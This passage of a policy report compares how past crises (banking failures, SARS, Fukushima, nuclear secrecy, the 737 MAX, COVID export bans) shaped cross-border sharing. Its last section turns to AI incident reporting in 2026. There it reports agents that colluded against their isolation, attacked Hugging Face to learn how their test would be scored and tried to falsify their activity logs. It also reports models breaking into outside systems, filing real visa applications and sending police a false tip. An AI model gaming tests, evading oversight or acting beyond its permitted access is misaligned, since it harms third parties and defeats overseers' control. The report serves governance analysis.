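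The Concordat also had gaps. When the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for its Luxembourg holding company. The committee revised the Concordat the next year. A common minimum for bank capital followed only in 1988. Banks took even longer to deal with the danger Herstatt had exposed. A global system that releases both sides of a currency trade at the same time opened in 2002, 28 years after Herstatt failed.

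### SARS and the revised health regulations

When the lung disease SARS appeared, international health rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The first known cases occurred in November 2002 in Guangdong, a province in southern China, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 before health authorities stopped it in July.

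WHO's members asked for new rules in 1995, but the revision was slow until SARS. They then finished it in less than two years, adopting the revised International Health Regulations in May 2005. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency, whatever the disease. The regulations include several of the criteria for that assessment, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad.

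Unlike the nuclear treaty, the regulations also address governments that prefer to say nothing. WHO may ask a government to verify reports from doctors, journalists or other countries, and the government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. If it refuses WHO's offer to assess the risk together, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it.

The regulations are binding. Under WHO's constitution, new regulations apply to every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so they took effect without the usual wait for parliaments to approve them. But WHO cannot fine a government that hides an outbreak or send investigators without the government's consent, and both limits mattered again when COVID-19 appeared. The regulations also required poorer countries to build disease surveillance systems without guaranteeing the money.

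### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. If a severe accident were enough to produce stronger shared rules, this one should have, because the public knew about it within hours, a safety treaty existed, and its members already had a review process for discussing changes.

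In December 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would require countries to design and build nuclear plants so that an accident would not cause long-term contamination beyond the site. Countries would also have to apply that objective to existing plants when deciding on safety improvements. Four months later, two-thirds of the members present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

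The IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015) reports that the conference, held in Vienna on February 9, 2015, concluded that consensus on the amendment was impossible and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration sets much the same objective for new plants as the Swiss text. For existing plants, it calls on governments to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, wording close to that of the 1994 treaty. The declaration is not legally binding, but members agreed to cover its principles in their national reports and to review one another's progress.

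Diplomats quoted in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) said Russia and the United States had opposed the amendment. Opponents argued that parliaments would take years to ratify it, and a senior US official thought the process would distract members from participating fully in the existing reviews. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called the opposition mainly political. He thought some governments would have found it very hard to get an amended treaty approved at home, and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

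The amendment rules also favored opponents. If the conference could not reach consensus, the treaty allowed it to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of all members, after which three-quarters had to ratify it. With 77 members, that meant about 52 votes and 58 ratifications. The amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it, so Russia and the United States, which had many of the world's reactors, could have stayed under the old rules even if it passed.

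The participants therefore chose to proceed only by consensus, which gave every government a veto. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference, warned that a "two tiered" system would be a clear loss. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (2015), the head of the Russian delegation similarly welcomed the fact that the convention had stayed intact and its members had not split.

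Timing may also have hurt the proposal. It came 33 months after the accident, by which time many governments had tested their plants against extreme events and IAEA members had adopted an action plan. The worst harm was also inside Japan, so fewer governments had to answer to injured citizens of their own.

The content of the proposal probably mattered more. Austria, Finland and West Germany asked for binding standards within months of Chernobyl, when public anger was fresh and contamination covered much of Europe, and they failed too. After both accidents, governments with large nuclear industries accepted a duty to report but refused new outside limits on how they built or ran their plants.

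*International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from the Swiss regulator ENSI, called the declaration a success for Switzerland. The regulator had reason to present a compromise that way, but the description is partly fair. The declaration put the Swiss objective on the agenda of future reviews, whereas an amendment might have had no effect for years while it waited for 58 ratifications.

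### What the parties shared and how long it took

| Accident | Agreement | Time from the accident | What the parties shared | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months | Warnings and a channel for help | Binding, with wide discretion |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | WANO | 3 years | Methods and visits among operators | Voluntary |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | National reports and peer review | Binding, without inspections |
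| Herstatt, June 1974 | Basel Concordat | 15 months | Supervisory duties, information and some inspections by consent | Not binding |
| SARS, November 2002 | International Health Regulations | 2.5 years | Warnings, including from unofficial sources | Binding, without penalties |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration | Almost 4 years | Safety objectives and reports on progress | Not binding |

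The fastest agreement required little of governments and was based on an existing draft. Giving a warning causes a government some embarrassment, while a safety standard can force it to rebuild or close a power station. A small group of officials also reached the Concordat quickly because they could agree on it without asking their parliaments.

Governments transferred very little authority. The clearest example of a transfer is WHO's right to tell other countries about an outbreak when the affected government will not cooperate. The closest precedent for testing another country's AI models is in banking, where supervisors could examine the foreign offices of their own country's banks if the host country agreed. But a British institute that tests an American model is examining another country's company, and has less to offer in return.

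### Are these just chosen successes?

Jankowitsch-Prevor notes that the Torrey Canyon oil spill and the chemical accident at Seveso in Italy also produced new international rules. These cases cannot show how often an accident leads to shared rules, because they come from histories of existing treaties. Accidents that led to no treaty have no such history and are harder to find.

Nuclear power allows a better comparison because it had several serious accidents with different results. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989, and no treaty followed. Three Mile Island was public from the start but did little harm abroad, and it led to guidelines and voluntary visits. Governments accepted binding duties only after Chernobyl, which spread contamination across borders and exposed a failure to warn. After Fukushima they adopted a declaration.

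This pattern fits the idea that visible harm to foreigners helps lead to international rules, but four accidents are too few to prove it. The accidents also happened under different political conditions. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan publicly supported closer international work on nuclear safety, and a more defensive Soviet leader might have blocked the conventions.

If this selection of cases is biased, it should make governments look more willing to share than they usually are. Yet even in these cases, no government had to admit foreign inspectors against its will or let another country examine a reactor or a bank before it opened. Early access to a frontier model would be a larger concession than any these accidents produced.

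## Shocks that led to national control and lost access

Other shocks have led governments to share less, even with allies that had helped them build the technology. The closest precedent for the 2026 dispute over British testing came 80 years earlier, when Congress made it illegal to tell the British how to build an atomic bomb. Britain had helped the United States develop the bomb, and the Second World War had ended less than a year before.

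### Britain and the 1946 Atomic Energy Act

In August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined the British atomic bomb project to the much larger American one. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. A year later the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. Both agreements were secret, and neither went to Congress for approval.

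On September 5, 1945, three days after Japan formally surrendered, a Soviet cipher clerk named Igor Gouzenko left his embassy in Ottawa with evidence of a spy ring. One of its sources was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at a nuclear laboratory in Montreal and given the Soviets small samples of uranium. The story reached the press in February 1946. British police arrested Nunn May in March, and on May 1 a London court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

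Congress was writing its first atomic energy law in those months. The bill Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, before the spy ring became public, had fairly liberal rules on scientific information. A Senate committee tightened them in the spring of 1946, and President Harry Truman signed the law on August 1.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered all information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power. This information was secret unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who passed it on to benefit a foreign nation could go to prison for up to 20 years. If the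 offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. The law made no exception for allies. Only international arrangements made after its enactment could override it, which ruled out the wartime agreements.

The spy cases were only part of the reason. Many members of Congress already wanted to keep the bomb an American monopoly, and few knew what Roosevelt had promised. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if the Senate had seen the Quebec Agreement. But Nunn May gave supporters of secrecy an example of an allied scientist who had passed nuclear material to Moscow. In terms of the sharing rule described earlier, his case made a leak seem more likely when Hiroshima had already shown how much damage one could do.

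The ban delayed Britain's bomb but didn't stop it, because British scientists had brought home much of what they learned at Los Alamos. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off the Australian coast in October 1952. Britain had spent scarce money repeating work the Americans had done.

The United States and Britain resumed a limited exchange of atomic information in January 1948, partly because the United States wanted a larger share of the uranium they had been buying jointly from the Belgian Congo. Britain also gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb. Talks about a wider exchange collapsed in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

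### What restored nuclear cooperation in 1958

Congress relaxed the law in 1954, but only enough to let allies learn facts their armed forces needed for planning, such as the size and effects of American weapons. The larger change followed the launch of Sputnik on October 4, 1957. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was in Washington within three weeks. At the end of the visit, he and President Dwight Eisenhower issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (The American Presidency Project, 1957), in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the atomic energy law. Four days later, Macmillan told the House of Commons that the declaration's main purpose was to establish "the principle of interdependence" (Hansard, 1957).

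Sputnik helps explain the timing. A country that could put a satellite into orbit would soon be able to launch a nuclear warhead at an American city, so Washington had more use for an ally's scientists. But the amendment Congress passed in the summer of 1958 allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Britain qualified easily because it had exploded a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton in November 1957, but France did not qualify because it had not yet tested any bomb.

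The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958, and it took effect a month later. CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)* (1958) describes the agreement as mainly about exchanging classified information on the production and use of nuclear weapons. The agreement is still in force.

By then the United States had less to lose from sharing. Britain and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs already, so either would have learned less from a leak than in 1946. Britain had also introduced stricter security checks after the Fuchs case, and Eisenhower had long thought the 1946 Act a mistake. Sputnik and the British test came only five weeks apart, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The condition Congress wrote into the law suggests Sputnik alone would not have been enough.

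In the same weeks, the British government suppressed the details of a serious nuclear accident. On October 10, 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale in northwest England and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. Macmillan received a frank report on the causes later that month, but he published only a milder summary because he feared the full text would shake American confidence in British competence while Congress was considering the new law. The public could not read the full report until 1988. An AI agreement that grants access only to countries with good safety records could give governments the same reason to hide accidents.

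Britain regained access to American bomb designs in 1958, after building its own hydrogen bomb. AISI would find that hard to copy, because a testing institute cannot build a frontier model. The institute could still develop testing skills that American agencies lack, which would give those agencies a reason to share, though probably a weaker one than Britain's hydrogen bomb did.

### India's 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

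On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. This surprised the US government, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of a test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided the heavy water the reactor needed.

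The test showed that India could now make a nuclear explosive and that the exporters' safeguards had failed to prevent it. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a record of Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitting to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

Part of the problem was a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty required international safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment, but it did little to discourage exporters from selling the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, the two main ways to make material for a bomb. A committee of exporters had begun listing goods that needed safeguards, but the list did not cover the technology itself. France, a major exporter, had refused to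 sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee, so it could sell to buyers that other countries turned down.

Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, public conference and a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers, and he chose the meeting. The founding members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Remarkably, both superpowers agreed to take part in the middle of the Cold War.

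France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats feared that countries without nuclear industries would see the group as a "cartel", and that the other members would press France into policies it disliked. Kissinger promised that the group would decide only by consensus. That persuaded France to join, and probably Japan and West Germany too, but it also meant the rules could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept.

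The guidelines that nuclear suppliers approved in the autumn of 1975 called for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology and regular consultation about difficult cases, and listed items that should be exported only under international safeguards. The guidelines were not legally binding, but suppliers that had been competing for reactor sales now discussed those sales with one another in order to refuse some customers. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up buying a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, and France backed out of a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978.

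Buyers had no seat in the group, and they could not read its guidelines until the International Atomic Energy Agency published them in 1978. Many developing countries objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, and that a few exporters were changing the terms in private. Suppliers could reply that the same treaty obliged them not to help anyone build a bomb, and that India had shown how easily a peaceful program could become a military one.

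The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978, went further than the group's guidelines. Most countries without recognized nuclear weapons could import American reactors and fuel only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The law also applied to existing customers. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to the Tarapur power station near Bombay, but India refused the new condition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously in 1980 against licensing two fuel shipments. Carter overruled it, and the Senate let his decision stand by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel.

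Customers with more bargaining power did better. The European Community also resisted renegotiating its nuclear agreement on American terms, but successive US presidents issued annual waivers that allowed its supplies to continue.

The suppliers' group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. It met again only after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's secret nuclear program had advanced. This second shock led the members to agree on the stricter rule and adopt it.

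The record on India itself is mixed. According to the National Security Archive, an American official who assessed the 1975 guidelines thought they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing nuclear weapons with its own technology. India did so and tested weapons again in 1998. Ten years later the suppliers exempted it from their main rule. Sood, in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*, argues that the 1998 tests gave India room to claim credit for not spreading nuclear technology and to win acceptance as a responsible nuclear power. India regained access after 34 years, once it had shown, as Britain had, that it could manage without it.

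The countries that build frontier models could form a similar group, in which they exchange test results with each other and agree not to give other governments early access. By the five signs used in this report, two or three countries would gain shared evaluation, and all other countries would have less access than before.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the loss of trust in a home regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes led importing countries to rely less on the exporter's tests. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

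Other countries had long relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge the safety of American aircraft. Under a US-EU agreement that took effect in 2011, the authority in the country of design does most of the testing, and the importing authority concentrates on new or unusual features before issuing its own approval. This is a limited form of mutual recognition, because the importing authority repeats little of the work but can still refuse approval.

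After the second crash, foreign authorities stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore were among those that followed on March 12. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on March 13, a few hours after Canada did, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

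| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 2020 |

The FAA then invited foreign experts to examine its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review began in April 2019 with members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China took part despite its trade war with the United States.

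The panel reported in October that Boeing's certification documents had not presented the software as one complete function, and that the FAA had not known enough about it to assess it properly. The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. The review was an unusually open response to a fault, but the panel had no authority to decide whether the MAX could return to service.

Each regulator decided for itself whether to clear the MAX. Patrick Ky, head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that his agency would approve Boeing's design changes itself rather than delegate the task to the FAA. The agency also made its own test flights. When it cleared the aircraft, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it got Boeing to commit to improving the sensor system further. China required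 approved design changes, suitable pilot training and clear findings from the accident investigations. It cleared the MAX more than a year after the United States did, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Relations between China and the United States were poor throughout, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that delay was about safety.

The transatlantic agreement survived, but European regulators relied on it less. They said they would examine American designs more closely, and did so with Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that strengthened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees. When one authority accepts another's tests, it also accepts any mistakes in them, so a serious failure by one authority can lead others to repeat its work even if the agreement stays in force.

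European and Chinese aviation authorities could stop Boeing from selling the MAX to their countries' airlines, so Boeing had to answer their questions. Most AI testing institutes lack this kind of power. AISI can warn that a model is dangerous, but it cannot keep the model off the British market. The European Commission comes closer to having that power, because the AI Act gives it legal powers over models sold in the European Union.

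### Export bans during COVID-19

During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments restricted exports of medical goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2020) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports by late April 2020. In early March, Germany blocked exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to other members of the European Union, while hospitals in northern Italy were filling with patients. It lifted the ban within weeks, after the Union adopted controls on exports to the rest of the world. European countries were again sharing with one another while restricting outsiders, much as the nuclear suppliers had done.

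World trade rules did little to prevent this. They generally prohibit export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve critical shortages of essential products, according to SABC News's account of the WTO's findings. The WTO called the restrictions understandable but warned that they could cut off import-dependent countries and disrupt the supply chains manufacturers needed to raise production.

In early April 2020, the Trump administration asked the American manufacturer 3M to stop sending protective masks to Canada and Latin America. The company replied publicly that other countries might retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer masks. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks, mainly from its factories in China, and continue its exports. The administration reversed course quickly because it needed 3M's foreign supplies. The episode is an earlier case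 of the White House trying to cut off an ally through a request to a company.

Something similar happened with vaccines in 2021. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, had a contract to supply COVAX, a program that provided vaccines to lower-income countries. The contract covered 64 of them and included money to expand the institute's production. Even so, Gavi (2021), the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, announced on March 25 that deliveries would be late because India was facing a new wave of infections. The institute had delivered 28 million doses by then, according to Fortune (2021).

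Accounts differ on who stopped the exports. A government spokesman told Fortune that India had not officially banned them, and the company said it was prioritizing domestic needs. But a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post cited two sources who said India had temporarily halted all major exports of the vaccine. Both could be true, since a government can persuade a company to stop exporting without issuing a formal order. The effect on foreign buyers was the same, but the lack of a formal ban made it harder to know whom to challenge or when supplies would resume. The company did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November 2021.

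The European Union was discussing its own vaccine export controls at the time. It had required manufacturers to seek permission for many exports since January, and in early March Italy used that system to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. Export controls were thus common among both rich and poor producers, and a government that refused to use them risked making its citizens wait while locally made doses went abroad.

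The pandemic also showed that a country can lose access to others by reporting a danger. The health regulations that followed SARS already required governments to report outbreaks promptly. South Africa announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on November 25, 2021, and Britain and other countries began restricting travel from southern Africa within about a day. South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. Supporters of the restrictions wanted time to learn how dangerous the variant was, but the restrictions may have made other governments less willing to report the next one.

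### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization tried to address some of these problems in a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on May 20, 2025, more than five years after the first export bans. No government can sign it yet, because the adopting resolution, WHO (2025), opens it for signature only after members agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

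The treaty's language on export restrictions is weak. In the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), the parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. A government could repeat most of the export restrictions of 2020 and 2021 and still argue that it had complied.

The treaty relies more on an exchange. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its vaccines, tests and treatments available to the World Health Organization as they were produced. It would donate at least half of that, or 10 percent of production, and offer the rest at affordable prices. The treaty puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", but leaves the rules for the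 exchange to the annex.

Negotiators have disagreed mainly about control. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals from July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the country that finds a pathogen would keep control of samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer more flexible ways to obtain the data. Supporters of the European model worry that strict conditions would slow research and drive companies to get their data elsewhere.

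Developing countries want standard contracts that commit manufacturers in advance. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the European Union opposes such contracts. Buder describes a narrower disagreement in which both models include binding contracts, but the European Union and other industrialized countries object to applying every obligation from the earliest stages of research. That leaves more room for compromise than a dispute over whether to have contracts at all.

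The demand for contracts makes sense after the failed vaccine deliveries of 2021, although a contract did not protect COVAX when India needed the doses itself. At the November 2026 talks, Pakistan's delegation explained why developing countries would not rely on goodwill: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also quotes Algeria's objection to a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Governments without frontier models could make a similar argument about AI incidents, since they might send a developer's home country reports of damage and get no early access to the next model in return.

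The United States, home to several major vaccine makers, left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and is not taking part in the talks. An annex could still bind American companies that chose to sign contracts, but the treaty would not require the US government to allow the doses to be exported.

Members missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. The ninth round of talks ended on November 13 without an agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on both access and benefits, as quoted in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for a vote, more than seven years after the pandemic began.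 The 60 ratifications can begin only after that vote.

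## How AI incidents become known and whether reports cross borders

Treaties require governments to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but no comparable treaty covers AI. When models broke into outside systems in 2026, their developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Foreign governments often had to rely on public blog posts and newspaper articles.

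### Who found the 2026 incidents and who published them

Hugging Face announced the July break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, the day before its own announcement, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agent's behavior was.

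OpenAI then let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days investigating at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI's software would score their test.

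The investigators had unusual access, but OpenAI set the limits. It chose a period that ended on July 13, which left out a later break-in to its own systems, and it excluded its response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR said it knew of no important removal that the report did not mention. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, August 26. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

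On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. It had found three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). In one case, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers before it was removed about an hour later, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

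Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September after a much larger search. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It is less clear whether the company told any government about the first three cases. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered a question about this.

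*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose a break-in during testing. Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. It told the public almost two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) also describes how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Government testers had accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that AISI reported on August 4.

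In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the company told the department on October 8 and published its own account a day later, without naming the systems affected.

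| Incident | Who found it | Who made it public, and when | Governments told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its models | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | EU |
| Anthropic models in outside systems, three cases | Anthropic | Anthropic, July 30 | Unclear |
| Anthropic model in outside systems, fourth case | Anthropic | Anthropic, September | Unclear |
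| Meta model in another company's systems | Unclear | Meta, early August | Unclear |
| Google model in three companies' systems | Unclear | Google, September, after a press query | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent in Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | Press reports by late September | Australia, a month after discovery |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | Anthropic | Anthropic and Axios, October 9 | US State Department, October 8 |

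Developers found many of these cases through their own searches, so the public list depends on how hard each company looked and what it chose to publish, and it is probably incomplete. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer that publishes more incidents than its rivals may simply be searching its records more carefully.

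Detection can also take longer than notification. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened it much. Anthropic has since revised its testing process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

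### What the reporting laws required

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has broken into someone else's systems, according to Fischer and Presta. The states have gone further. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The definition is narrow because most of it depends on injuries or catastrophic harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That part comes closest to the Hugging Face case, because some agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own activity. But state officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026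 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

A high threshold is reasonable in some ways, since a small state office could not investigate every misbehaving test model, and many minor reports might hide the serious ones. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 was meant to give lawmakers better evidence about AI risks. A law with that purpose should probably cover an incident in which hundreds of agents attacked another company.

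New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report, but Fischer and Presta say both define a reportable incident essentially as California does. Regulators in those states would therefore hear sooner about the same small set of events, and no break-in so far has clearly met the definition.

New York has also created an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce its law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) doubt that the office will learn of enough incidents. The law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, but much of the danger depends on what an agent can do and where someone uses it. A developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn how the model behaves on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports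 from the companies that deploy models as well as those that build them.

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty. Serious incidents must be reported to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

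OpenAI may not have had to report the attack at all. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Act regulates models on the European market, but an internal research model carried out most of the attack. A company could use either point to avoid reporting a future incident.

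European law did not require an independent outside investigation either; METR's work took place because OpenAI agreed to it. The AI Office can investigate incidents itself, and has done so, but GovAI notes that the Act does not require outside experts to examine an incident or developers to share its lessons with the rest of the industry.

Britain has concentrated on the organizations that suffer attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would require operators of essential services, data centers and some technology suppliers to report significant cyber incidents. If an AI agent disrupted a British hospital's computers, the hospital or its supplier could have to report the incident, but might not know that an AI system was responsible. The AI's developer would not have to report anything. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,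 a British think tank, warned that the responsible government department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and should not have to learn of new harms from the news.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers, to the state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Below the threshold, officials said |
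| New York, RAISE Act | Developers, to the state | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU, AI Act | Developers, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | OpenAI reported it, though its duty to do so is disputed |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and some suppliers, to their regulators and the national cyber agency | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full one | No duty on OpenAI as the developer |

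### The Super Intelligence Force and its demand for disclosure

In early September, the White House's plan for overseeing frontier models had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). About a month later, President Donald Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies a week earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

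Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It also started without the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for protecting American computer networks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

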